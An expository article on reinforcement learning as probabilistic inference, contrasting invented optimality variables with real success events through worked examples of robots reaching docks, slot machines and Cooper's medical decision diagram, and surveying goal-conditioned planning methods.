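# Real success events and invented optimality variables in reinforcement learning as inference

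## How acting becomes a question of inference, and what counts as observing success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions, where each action changes the situation in which the next is chosen. The usual aim is to maximise a reward, a number the designer assigns to each step. Since the early 2000s, a line of work called control as inference has restated that aim as a probability problem, in which we suppose that things went well and infer which actions probably led to that outcome.

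Versions of reinforcement learning as inference differ in what they mean by "things went well." Some use an optimality variable, an invented yes/no quantity that nobody ever observes and whose probability the designer computes from a reward. Others use a success event, which either happens in the world or doesn't, such as a robot reaching its charging dock or a program passing a set of tests. Both kinds of variable enter the same equations, so explaining how the choice between them matters takes some care.

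### From rewards to Bayes' rule

A state s describes the situation at one moment, and an action a is what the agent does in it. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward r(s, a) scores the step. One run from start to finish is a trajectory, τ, and its probability is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

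The agent chooses only the π factors, and the environment determines the rest. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the standard problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward under this distribution.

That is an optimisation problem with probabilities in it, and it contains no unknown to infer. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes exactly this point and then adds a "dummy variable" for optimality. Call the added variable O, and let its probability depend on states and actions. (Levine's tutorial attaches one such variable to every time step and sets them all to 1; a single O can stand for the lot.) Now there is something to condition on, and Bayes' rule gives the actions:

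p(a | s, O = 1) = p(a | s) × p(O = 1 | s, a) / p(O = 1 | s)

The denominator is the same for every action, so the probability of an action given the desired value is proportional to p(a | s) times the probability of that value given the action. The first factor is the action prior, the distribution over actions before conditioning on the desired value. Levine takes it to be uniform and notes that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other prior. In work on recorded data, the prior is the policy that produced the recordings.

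Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a small example of the rule. An agent chooses once between two arms of a slot machine. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495, the other with probability 0.505, and the original policy pulls each half the time, for an overall success rate of 0.5. Given success, the probabilities of the two arms are 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that copies those proportions succeeds with probability 0.50005, whereas always pulling the better arm would succeed with probability 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap. The gain is small because Bayes' rule gives the probability that each arm produced the success, rather than selecting the best arm. With an optimality variable, the designer can sharpen the preference at will by choosing how reward turns into probability (usually as an exponential of the reward divided by a "temperature"),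 whereas the success probabilities in this example are properties of the arms.

### Assumed luck

In the slot-machine example chance enters once, after the only choice. In longer problems chance events and actions alternate, and Bayes' rule applied to the whole trajectory revises beliefs about both. This is exact conditioning. Its effect on the dynamics is easy to write down:

p(s′ | s, a, O = 1) = p(s′ | s, a) × p(O = 1 | s′) / p(O = 1 | s, a)

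Next states that favour O = 1 become more probable than the world makes them.

In a made-up example, a safe action always leads to a state where O = 1 has probability 0.4. A gamble is equally likely to lead to a state where that probability is 1 or to one where it is 0.0004. The two actions have equal prior probability. The gamble's average probability of O = 1 is 0.5002, so exact conditioning on O = 1 gives the gamble a probability of 56% and the safe action 44%. In the conditioned model, the gamble also leads to the better state 99.96% of the time, although the real chance is 50%.

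According to Levine, exact conditioning treats the agent as if it had some control over the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. An agent with even a little of that control would sensibly use it to remove the rare disasters that make risky actions risky, so the resulting policies seek risk. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) adds that the recursion behind the exact posterior resembles the one for conventional risk-seeking control but does not coincide with it, so it is not obvious what the exact posterior optimises. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the optimism about the dynamics an artefact of exact inference.

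The usual remedy needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two agree and grows large when q puts probability where p puts almost none. Variational control looks for the distribution over trajectories that is closest, in this sense, to the conditioned one, but searches only among distributions whose dynamics equal the true dynamics. The dynamics terms then cancel from the ratio, and what remains to maximise is

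the average of log p(O = 1 | τ), minus the KL divergence of the policy from the action prior, summed over the steps.

Only the policy can change. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) states this assumption as the agent's belief that it has no control over the dynamics except through its actions.

In the numerical example, the average of the logarithms is −0.92 for the safe action and −3.91 for the gamble. These correspond to weights of 0.4 and 0.02, so variational control picks the safe action about 95% of the time. In this one-step case, the methods differ only in whether they average probabilities or, like variational control, their logarithms. The difference comes from the restriction on the dynamics rather than from approximation as such. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), which uses the same restricted family, derives that under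 another common approximation without this restriction, the dynamics again tilt towards high-value successors.

Which of the two answers is right depends on what O is. If O is an optimality variable, the probabilities 0.4 and 0.0004 merely encode rewards of −0.92 and −7.82. The designer then wants a high average reward, and exact conditioning badly overrates the gamble. If O is a success event and the same numbers are real frequencies, the gamble succeeds 50.02% of the time and the safe action 40% of the time, so exact conditioning correctly favors the gamble, while variational control rejects it. The problem is most severe when the trajectory fully determines whether the event occurs. A failed trajectory then has a success probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the objective rules out every policy that can fail at all. Fixing the dynamics corrects a false belief about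 the world, but when O is a real event it can also introduce unwanted caution, which methods that combine fixed dynamics with real success events have to address.

Using a real success event does not by itself remove the effect of luck. Russo distinguishes the states that successful trajectories visit from those a policy reaches by imitating their actions. The two can differ because successful trajectories include "lucky draws" from the environment, which imitation cannot re-create.

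*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how imitating successful runs can fail even when every recorded outcome really occurred. Its example is a gambling problem with three actions, which appear equally often in the data. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Of the recorded runs that earned exactly 1, a third took this gamble. A policy that imitates all the runs that earned 1 therefore averages −0.17, even with more data, although the first action guarantees 1.

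The imitating policy raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from a half to five sixths. It doesn't reach certainty because the action prior keeps some probability on the gamble. The average reward is still very poor because the event "earned exactly 1" doesn't reflect how large the losses are in the runs it excludes.

These effects fade as the dynamics become more predictable. When they are deterministic, each action has only one possible successor, so conditioning on success cannot make lucky transitions seem more likely. Russo notes that this is true of text generation, since choosing a word simply appends it to the text so far. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of randomness on 5,000 small synthetic problems, each with an all-or-nothing reward at the last step. They compared standard kinds of inference, including finding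 the single most probable trajectory and finding the best fixed sequence of actions, with their own approximate method, which plans for a policy that can react to events. Those two standard kinds, computed exactly, did better than the new method when the dynamics were nearly deterministic, but the new method beat all the others when randomness was high.

### What it takes to be an event

Papers often describe O = 1 as "observed", and Levine's tutorial compares optimality variables to the observations in a hidden Markov model, where visible data give evidence about hidden states. For planning, the word is misleading whether O stands for a real success event or an invented optimality variable. A robot planning a route to its dock has not arrived yet. It supposes that it will arrive, just as another robot might suppose that its steps are optimal. O = 1 plays the same role in both calculations,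 so whatever advantage a success event may have, it cannot be that the agent has already observed it.

The difference shows up after the attempt, when someone can check whether the robot reached the dock. With records of many attempts, anyone can estimate how often it arrives. If a model gave arrival a probability of 0.9 and the robot gets there in 100 attempts out of 200, the model was wrong.

When a step is "optimal" with probability 0.4, the designer has computed that number from a reward, and no series of trials can test it. Rawat describes the formula for it as a modelling assumption, whose form researchers chose so that the resulting policy would match a known kind of reinforcement learning. A designer who dislikes the robot's behaviour may change the reward, but that only changes what the designer wants and doesn't show that 0.4 was false.

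The probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who understood probabilities as the prices at which a person would accept bets, made a similar distinction. Somebody has to settle a bet, so it makes no sense to bet on a proposition whose truth the players will never learn. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014) develop the logic behind this conception in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*. De Finetti took a similar approach to coin-tossing. As Dawid explains in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, de Finetti starts from a person's probabilities for the tosses themselves and asks when those would justify a model with an unknown bias, instead of taking the bias for granted. By de Finetti's test, it makes sense to bet on arrival at a dock but not on optimality, because the players can learn whether the arrival happened but never whether the optimality variable is true.

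"Checkable" has to mean checkable in principle, by a person if not by the agent. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) builds a framework on events, but the agent only has to know how probable they are and does not need to observe them. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner is never told directly whether a room is clean and has to estimate this from its sensors. A person could inspect the room, so the event is real even if the robot's estimate is wrong. Fu and colleagues also write that any reward can count as the log-probability of some event, which one might call an "optimality event", but naming the event does not give anyone a way to check whether it happened.

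A construction using coin tosses shows why the other refinement is needed. Russo turns any total reward between 0 and 1 into a yes/no outcome by tossing a coin whose chance of heads equals the reward and counting heads as success. This is sound for Russo's purposes, since the success rate then equals the average reward, and it produces an observable outcome with a frequency. But it hardly makes the reward a success event. Given the trajectory, the designer stipulates the chance of heads, so repeated tosses would confirm only that the coin meets its specification.

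The two schemes differ in the link between the trajectory and the variable. The model of the dynamics can be wrong under either, since a robot that conditions on optimality may still mispredict where its wheels will take it. The link from what the robot did to whether it succeeded can also be a matter of fact, but only if success is a real event, although the designer still chooses which event to aim for.

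### Two routes to a dock

A small example is enough to compare the schemes. A robot has to reach its charging dock and can take either of two routes. The long route gets it there at step 10 with probability 0.9, and the short route gets it there at step 2 with probability 0.6. On both routes, a robot that arrives stays at the dock, and a robot that does not arrive at that step never does. Arrival is a success event by any standard, since a camera over the dock could confirm it. However, the instruction "reach the dock" does not specify when someone checks the camera.

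There are three views of what the choice of variable achieves in a case like this. On the first, the reward defines the task, and O is a calculating device that lets us apply the tools of probabilistic inference to that task. On this view, asking whether O "really" happened misunderstands its purpose.

Another approach starts with a real event rather than a reward. In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* (2021), Rudner, Pong and colleagues object that earlier work on control as inference took the reward as given. They specify a desired outcome, such as a robot being in a particular state, and derive a reward function from the inference problem.

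The sceptical view is that a success event only specifies the reward in another form. Somebody still chose the event, the action prior, when to check for success and the model that supplies its probability, and together those choices may fix the robot's preferences as firmly as a reward would.

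## The optimality variable as a calculating device

As a calculating device, the optimality variable only has to put a decision problem into a form that the many well-understood algorithms for computing probabilities can handle. Invented yes/no variables were used this way before control as inference, and an early version needs neither an exponential nor a temperature.

### A value rescaled into a probability

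A belief network is a diagram of chance variables and the dependencies between them. Standard algorithms compute the probability of any variable in it given the values of others. An influence diagram also contains decisions and a value to maximise. In 1988 Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, gave a recipe for turning the second kind of diagram into the first. Decisions become chance variables, and the value becomes a yes/no variable V, whose probability is the value function v on a new scale:

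P(V = T | the variables that v depends on) = (v + k₂) / k₁

Here k₁ is the highest value minus the lowest, and k₂ is the negative of the lowest value, so the worst outcome gets probability 0 and the best gets 1.

Cooper's example is easiest to follow as a medical decision. A patient has a disease with probability 0.4, and a positive test (C = T) raises this to 0.615. Action 1 is worth 4 if the patient has the disease and −1 otherwise, while Action 2 is worth −3 if the patient has the disease and 7 otherwise. Because the values run from −3 to 7, k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 3. Adding k₂ to each value and dividing by k₁ gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. Averaging over the diagnosis gives P(V = T | Action 1, C = T) = 0.51, which converts back to an expected value of 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. For Action 2, the probability is 0.385 and the expected value is 0.85. Action 1 is better on both scales, and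 the two scales always agree because averaging and linear rescaling can be done in either order.

Cooper's algorithm computes the probability of V = T under each action, rather than conditioning on V = T, and the agent takes the action with the highest probability. The action prior therefore makes no difference. When there are several decisions in a row, a recursion alternates between averaging over what the agent might observe, which is done by inference, and maximising over what it might do, which is done outside inference. Cooper acknowledges that this amounts to building and solving a decision tree.

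The recipe leaves the choice of algorithm open. Cooper imagines a treatment problem whose biology is so complex that exact methods may need exponential time. A Monte Carlo algorithm, which estimates probabilities by random simulation, can often approximate the value of each treatment much faster.

Shachter and Peot, in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (1992), use the same kind of rescaling and call the result a utility. They make the new variable an "observed" one, and the quotation marks are theirs. (One can also read such a probability as the chance of beating a random target, which would bring V closer to being an event.)

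### Sums that become products

Cooper's recipe rescales one value for the whole problem. In reinforcement learning a reward arrives at every step and the total is what counts, and a linear function of a total does not split into a separate factor for each step. An exponential does. With α for the temperature,

exp((r₁ + r₂) / α) = exp(r₁ / α) × exp(r₂ / α)

so each step can have its own optimality variable, with probability exp(reward / α), and the probability that all of them equal 1 is the exponential of the total reward. Suppose one path costs a robot 1 unit on each of two steps, while another costs nothing on the first step and 3 on the second. At a temperature of 1, the probability that both steps are optimal is 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14 on the first path and 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 on the second. If the paths are equally likely beforehand, conditioning gives the cheaper one a probability of 73%.

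Levine, whose tutorial is the standard account, grants that the exponential may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and justifies it by what follows from it. The model now has the same chain structure as a hidden Markov model, so the same backward pass solves it. Let β(s, a) be the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given the current state and action. At the last step it is exp(r / α). At earlier steps,

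β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a) / α) × the average of β(s′) over next states s′

where β(s′) is the average of β(s′, a′) over the action prior. The conditioned policy is the action prior multiplied by β(s, a) / β(s). The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the run, but a single sweep from the last step to the first replaces the whole enumeration.

Let Q(s, a) = α log β(s, a) and V(s) = α log β(s) be the scaled logarithms of these messages. With deterministic dynamics, the recursion becomes Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). This is the Bellman equation, the recursion behind most of reinforcement learning, except that V(s) is a "soft" maximum of Q over the actions, to which inferior actions still contribute a little.

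With random dynamics the exact recursion has the optimism described earlier, and holding the dynamics fixed removes it. The variational objective then takes a simple form. Since log p(O = 1 | τ) is now the total reward divided by α, multiplying the whole objective by α leaves

average total reward − α × (KL divergence of the policy from the action prior, summed over the steps).

If the action prior is uniform, subtracting the penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to adding α times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The resulting objective no longer contains O and is that of maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It approaches plain reward maximisation as the temperature α falls to zero.

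The exponential map can favor the worse treatment, as Cooper's patient shows. With exp(v) in place of the linear map, at a temperature of 1, the weights averaged over the diagnosis are 33.7 for Action 1 and 421.8 for Action 2. Exact conditioning with equal priors therefore gives Action 2, the worse treatment, a probability of 93%. This happens because conditioning on Action 2 and O = 1 also revises the diagnosis, lowering the probability of disease from 0.615 to below 0.0001. If that probability is instead held at 0.615, as variational control holds the dynamics fixed, Action 1 gets 77%. No non-constant map can both rank every gamble by its average value and turn sums into products, because the first requires a linear function and the second an exponential one.

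### Getting the original problem back

So far the device solves a slightly different problem from the designer's, because the entropy bonus keeps some probability on inferior actions. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, showed how to recover the original problem. Their variable equals 1 with probability exp(−η × cost), where η is a positive constant that they compare to an inverse temperature. They condition on what they call "artificial observations". Earlier work had planned trajectories successfully with this model, but its relation to ordinary control was unclear.

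The deterministic policy closest in KL divergence to the conditioned distribution provably solves an ordinary control problem, in which the cost of an action is its original cost minus (1/η) times the logarithm of its prior probability. A deterministic policy has no entropy, so only cost terms remain in the divergence. With a uniform prior, the extra term is the same for every action, so the problem reduces exactly to the original one for any value of η.

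Searching through deterministic policies is as hard as solving the original problem directly, so Rawlik and colleagues allow random ones and repeat the calculation. Each round finds the closest policy and makes it the action prior for the next. The expected cost never rises and converges to the lowest that any policy can achieve. For Cooper's patient, with the diagnosis held fixed and a temperature of 1, the probability of Action 1 is 77% after one round, 92% after two and 99.8% after five. The constant η affects how quickly the expected cost converges but not the value it converges to.

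This is a very strong case for treating the optimality variable as a calculating device, because nothing of the invented variable remains in the answer. The result depends on the dynamics being fixed. Rawlik and colleagues also show that repeating exact conditioning converges to the solution of a risk-sensitive problem, which approaches the ordinary problem only as η goes to zero. At a temperature of 1, Cooper's patient would end up with Action 2.

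### A "probability" of 1,097

The best outcome in Cooper's example has a value of 7, and exp(7) is about 1,097. This cannot be the probability that O = 1, because O = 0 would then have a probability of about −1,096. Any positive reward causes the same problem.

One repair is to subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, so that none is positive. Levine calls the resulting reward exactly equivalent, which is right when every run has the same number of steps, because the relative probabilities of trajectories stay the same. But if a run ends as soon as a robot reaches its dock, subtracting a constant at every step penalizes longer routes and may change which route is best.

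The other repair is to stop treating exp(r) as a probability. Levine points out that it can serve as an unnormalised potential, a non-negative weight on a state and action that can exceed one. The optimality variables can then be removed, and keeping them is "simply a notational convenience". Any variable, including a success event, can be removed from a calculation after conditioning on it, as long as its factor stays. But a factor of 1,097 would be a mistake about how often a success event happens, while for an optimality variable it does no harm because only the ratios between factors matter.

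The exponential does not follow from the meaning of "optimal" either. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) allows any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 and uses the exponential as an example. The choice can still matter a great deal in practice. Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, studies slot machines whose average payouts drift over time and whose individual payouts are noisy. Finding the optimal policy means considering all the machines jointly, which is notoriously hard. Conditioning on future optimality instead lets Piray treat each machine separately and derive a formula that scores it as its estimated payout plus a bonus for exploring it.

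Piray's probability of optimality is a logistic function of the discounted reward, so it always stays between 0 and 1. An appendix repeats the derivation with the exponential, which can exceed 1. Piray regards these values as "harmless for the inference itself", but the exponential version performed poorly in simulations with four machines that differed in both drift and noise. It lost 163.8 units of discounted reward relative to the best choices, compared with 39.2 for the logistic version and 59.5 for a policy that never explored.

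The reason is that noise affects the two curves differently. Averaging an exponential over noisy payouts multiplies it by a constant, which cancels when Bayes' rule normalises the result, so the score does not distinguish a noisy machine from a drifting one. The logistic curve flattens under noise, and the bonus shrinks as it should. Some of the gap probably comes from scale, because Piray's exponential bonus is 20 times the uncertainty about the payout. A higher temperature would reduce that bonus, but the noise would cancel at any temperature.

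### The device at work in 2026

Robotics papers still introduce the variable much as Rawlik and colleagues did. In *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation* (Long, Solak and Ajoudani, 2026), a robot arm swings a rope so that the rope's tip follows a path or avoids obstacles. The planner simulates many candidate motions and gives each a cost. An "auxiliary binary optimality variable" with probability proportional to exp(−cost / temperature) turns these costs into a distribution over motions. From this the planner keeps several motions that are both probable and different from one another, in case an obstacle moves. The quantity it maximises contains the costs, the log of the prior and a term for diversity, but not the optimality variable. Planning took 29% to 66% less time than with comparable methods because of how the planner updates its set of motions. *Sampling-Based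 Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) also uses the construction to define a target distribution that concentrates on the lowest-cost control sequences, and describes the exponentiated cost as the standard choice.

Papers sometimes describe the optimality variable in terms that go beyond its formula. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies, says that O = 1 may stand for reaching a goal, collecting a high reward or satisfying the constraints of a task. Reaching a goal would be a success event, but the paper's equation makes the probability of O = 1 proportional to the exponential of the summed rewards, whatever those rewards are.

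*VariBASed* (2026), which covers planning in environments that the agent is still learning about, describes how random rewards can lead an agent to seek out noise. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives a normally distributed reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. At a temperature of 1, the steady action has a weight of e, about 2.7, and the noisy one a weight of e², about 7.4, so the agent favors the noisy action despite its lower average reward. *VariBASed* avoids this by making the outcome variable depend only on the mean reward. A designer can do this because the variable is invented, but could not choose what a real event, such as a robot arriving at its dock, depends on.

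### Evidence that nobody gathered

One can object to calling O = 1 "evidence" because conditioning on it adds no information beyond what the reward already contains. The probability of O = 1 is a function of the reward. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) notes that perception, by contrast, conditions on past observations. Those observations could have been different.

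*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows what can go wrong when an agent has something to learn. In its example, the agent chooses repeatedly among many actions. The first gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over a long enough run, the agent should try the second action once, since it loses at most 3 compared with taking the first action and learns which reward the second gives.

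For the second action, the exponential likelihood uses only the expected reward, which is 0. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, the agent picks this action about 0.4% of the time, although it believes the action has a 50% chance of being the best. Nearly all the probability goes to the 98 actions that certainly aren't the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that this "posterior" generally has no close relation to the agent's real probability that an action is optimal.

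*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines "optimal" so that it is either true or false that a state and action are optimal at a given step. They are optimal if the best policy for the actual environment leads to that state and takes that action there. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it can assign this a genuine probability and revise it as data come in. The paper tests this on a chain of states with an unknown reward of +1 or −1 at the far end and a tiny penalty for each step towards it. An agent using the exponential method leaves the chain with probability one half at every state, so the expected number of attempts needed to reach the end doubles with each state added. An agent acting on the genuine probabilities needs two attempts on average, however long the chain. *What Information Buys in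 Active Inference* gives a matching general result that, on some problems, the losses of control as inference grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

The reply is that nobody meant O = 1 as evidence. Cooper's diagram and the rope planner's simulator both supply the dynamics and the values, so all that remains is computation. Watson and Peters (2022), in *Inferring Smooth Control*, state the device without mentioning an observation. For any loss and any prior, multiplying the prior by exp(−loss / temperature) and normalising gives the distribution that minimises the average loss plus the temperature times the KL divergence from the prior. This optimisation theorem holds whether or not the exponential is the probability of anything.

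Watson and Peters are equally practical about the temperature. Their methods adjust it to the number of simulated samples, so that the answer doesn't depend on only a few of them. It is reasonable to choose an algorithm's setting according to how many simulations a robot's computer can run, though it would be odd to set a fact about the world that way.

The reply seems right but incomplete, and O'Donoghue and colleagues concede much of it, noting that these algorithms perform well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Their objection applies to anyone who interprets the output as a belief. If the calculation gives Action 1 a probability of 77%, that means choosing it 77% of the time, and it would be wrong to tell the patient that the treatment has a 77% chance of being the right one.

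The device also needs a reward. For the robot with two routes to its dock, a designer might give 10 for arrival and subtract 0.2 for each step of the route, whether or not the robot arrives. The long route then has an expected reward of 7 and the short one 5.6. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the expected rewards are 4 and 5, so the short route is better. Either penalty gives a valid optimality variable, and the inference will find the best route for whichever one the designer picks.

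## Planning by conditioning on arrival at a goal state

In the last example, the designer had to choose a penalty per step before inference could begin, and that penalty determined which route was best. Researchers in the early 2000s tried to plan without such a number. They specified where a robot starts and where it must end, and used Bayes' rule to find the actions in between.

### Fixing both ends of the trajectory

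Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior distributions. Planning then meant computing the posterior over actions, conditioned on reaching the goal state within a specified number of steps, T:

p(actions | start, goal) ∝ p(actions) × p(goal after T steps | start, actions)

With a uniform action prior, the most probable sequence of actions given arrival at the goal is the one with the best chance of reaching it. The equation contains no reward, exponential or temperature. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) links this to ordinary planning by explaining that when the whole task is to achieve a goal by the last step, the value of a state is the probability of achieving the goal from there.

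Someone still has to choose the deadline T, and that choice now determines the route, as the penalty did before. The robot's long route reaches the dock at step 10 with probability 0.9, and its short route reaches it at step 2 with probability 0.6. If T is anywhere from 2 to 9, only the short route can succeed, so conditioning on arrival gives it a probability of 100%. If T is 10 or more, the long route becomes the more probable plan, with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

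### The most probable way to arrive

Finding the best sequence of actions exactly is an NP-complete problem, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The problem is hard because the chance of success for each candidate sequence is a sum over all the paths of states that might follow. In *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, Verma and Rao (2005) looked instead for the single most probable combination of actions and states that connects the start to the goal, called the most probable explanation. Standard algorithms can find this efficiently.

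Choosing the action in the most probable explanation can lead to the wrong action. Suppose action A reaches the goal along one path with probability 0.4, while action B reaches it along any of three paths with probability 0.3 each. Action B succeeds 90% of the time, but the most probable explanation contains action A, because 0.4 is larger than 0.3.

Verma and Rao measured how much planning with the most probable explanation reduces the chance of success in a 7 × 7 maze where moves don't always go as intended. They computed a plan from every starting cell and averaged the probability of reaching the goal in time. When a typical move went as intended 94% of the time, plans from the most probable explanation succeeded with probability 0.619, compared with 0.633 for the best action sequences. When a typical move went as intended only 70% of the time, the probabilities were 0.155 and 0.470.

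They presented their approach as needing no reward or utility function, but they also wanted their robot to take the shortest path, which is a preference beyond arrival. Conditioning on "at the goal after T steps" does not produce that preference by itself. A robot one cell to the left of its goal, with two steps to go, can move right and then stay put, or stay put and then move right. Both plans end at the goal, and with a uniform action prior they are equally probable.

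The solution was to add a "reached" variable, which equals 1 whenever the robot is at the goal, and to give staying put a very high prior probability when the variable is 1. This makes moving first and waiting afterwards much more probable than waiting first. The changed action prior has the same effect on the plan as a reward for speed, although the model includes no such reward.

The paper also used successful plans to learn a policy. The robot tried plans from random starting cells and counted the actions it took in each cell, using only the attempts that reached the goal. After enough attempts, the most frequent action in every cell matched the optimal one for all three goals in the maze.

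### Ambiguous sensors, and the return of rewards

A delivery robot in an office may not know which corridor it is in, because its laser range finder gives much the same readings in several of them. *Planning and Acting in Uncertain Environments using Probabilistic Inference* (Verma and Rao, 2006) extends the method to such cases by adding the sensor readings to the model. The robot finds the most probable combination of states, future actions and future readings, given the goal and its readings and actions so far. It takes the first action, compares the new reading with the one it expected, and replans only if they differ.

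The tests used two standard simulated office layouts, Hallway and Hallway2, with 57 and 89 states. The robot reached its goal in all 251 runs on each. Q-MDP, an older approximation, reached the goal in 47.4% of runs on Hallway and 25.9% on Hallway2, while two specialised solvers scored between 96% and 100%. However, the limit of 251 steps per run is generous, and the percentage of arrivals does not show how quickly the robot reached the goal.

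The same paper concedes that its goal problem is a special case of reward maximisation, with a high reward at the goal and zero or negative rewards elsewhere. It also points out that many robots have to avoid undesirable places or expensive actions on the way. To handle these, Verma and Rao gave every step a yes/no variable with

p(R = 1 | s, a) = exp(γᵗ × reward / λ)

after shifting the rewards so that the largest is zero. Here γ is an optional discount factor and λ is a weight. They then set R = 1 at every step as "evidence", with the quotation marks in the original. This is the optimality variable under another name, with λ as the temperature. With it, the method earned average rewards of 0.51 and 0.34 on the two layouts, close to the 0.53 and 0.35 of the best specialised solvers.

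The model now contains a real event at the end of the trajectory and an invented variable at every earlier step, and the inference algorithm treats them alike. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) also combines the two in a single definition of "optimality". At the last step it means reaching the goal, while at earlier steps it encodes running costs.

When a model contains both a real arrival event and invented optimality variables, λ determines how much cost an extra chance of arrival is worth. Suppose each step towards the dock costs 0.1 and the deadline is 10 steps. The long route scores log 0.9 − 1/λ and the short one log 0.6 − 0.2/λ, so the long route is better if λ is above about 2 and the short one is better if λ is below that. Experience with the robot could correct the arrival probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but not λ.

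### Plans that cannot react

Even when a robot's only aim is to reach a goal state, evaluating a plan fixed in advance can badly underestimate how often the robot could succeed. The best fixed sequence of actions succeeds at least as often as the most probable trajectory to the goal occurs, since other trajectories may also end there. The best policy does at least as well as the best fixed sequence, because it can choose each action after seeing what has happened. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove a general version of this ordering, and in their synthetic tests fixed plans fell behind as randomness increased. When the dynamics are deterministic and the first state is known, the three probabilities are equal because nothing unexpected can happen.

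They group Attias with those who look for the single most probable trajectory, whereas Verma and Rao describe Attias's algorithm as approximating the best fixed sequence of actions. On either reading, the plan does not account for the robot's ability to revise its actions later.

Replanning only partly helps with this. In the maze, a robot that carried out its whole plan before making another needed exponentially more steps as the noise increased, while one that replanned at the first unexpected outcome handled the noise well. But replanning after an unexpected outcome does not correct the estimate that led to the first action.

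Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a problem to expose this. An agent must be at a goal position at the last of seven time steps. It cannot wait there, because any action it takes at the goal moves it to another position at random. From any other position it can jump straight to the goal, but the correct jump depends on the position. The agent can also turn down a dial, which makes any jump more likely to land on the goal but cuts the reward from 1 to 0.33.

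A planner that searched for policies left the dial alone, waited until the last moment, and jumped from wherever it was, earning 1. A planner that evaluated fixed sequences spent five steps turning the dial all the way down and earned 0.33. Although it replanned after every step, it always evaluated the future as if it would have to act without further observations.

A similar weakness appears in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), which tests agents in a maze where they can visit an informative cue or settle for a safe option. An agent that evaluated fixed plans visited the cue in only 66% of 200 episodes, because its evaluation did not account for being able to use the information later. Two methods that evaluated policies visited the cue every time and succeeded in 100% and 94% of episodes. The paper attributes their success partly to a built-in preference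 for information, since methods without one also did not reliably seek out the cue.

A robot can avoid fixed plans by conditioning one action at a time on its current state and the goal. Verma and Rao give a counterexample to this approach as well. In a version with concrete numbers, a robot has two steps to reach its goal. If it goes left, it enters a room with two doors, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. If it goes right, it enters a room where any action reaches the goal with probability 0.8. Going left and taking the correct door always works. But a uniform action prior treats the later choice between the doors as random, even though the robot will condition on the goal again in that room and take the correct door. Left is therefore assigned a 50% chance of success and right 80%, so conditioning on arrival gives right a probability of 62%.

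### A random time to check

In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) objected that these methods require the planner to fix T "ad hoc" and that the resulting plan does not maximise expected return, the total reward an agent can expect when later rewards count for less. Their solution starts by replacing the single deadline with many possible ones.

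They imagine a separate problem for each length T = 0, 1, 2 and so on. All of these share the same dynamics and the same policy, and each produces a single yes/no reward r, at its final step. The agent does not know which problem it is in. The time prior gives the probability of each length,

p(T) = (1 − γ)γᵀ

where γ is the discount factor. This is a geometric distribution: after each step, the run ends with probability 1 − γ. The probability of r = 1 under a policy π is then an average over the lengths:

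p(r = 1; π) = Σ (1 − γ)γᵀ × p(r = 1 | T; π) = (1 − γ) × V(π)

V(π) is the ordinary discounted value, in which a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Since 1 − γ is the same for every policy, the policy most likely to produce r = 1 also has the highest value.

The mixture of lengths expresses the sum of rewards as an average over possible end times, so a reward between 0 and 1 can serve directly as a probability, without an exponential. Toussaint, Harmeling and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic inference for solving (PO)MDPs*, mention exponentiated rewards as an alternative but choose the mixture partly because it handles discounting without a fixed horizon.

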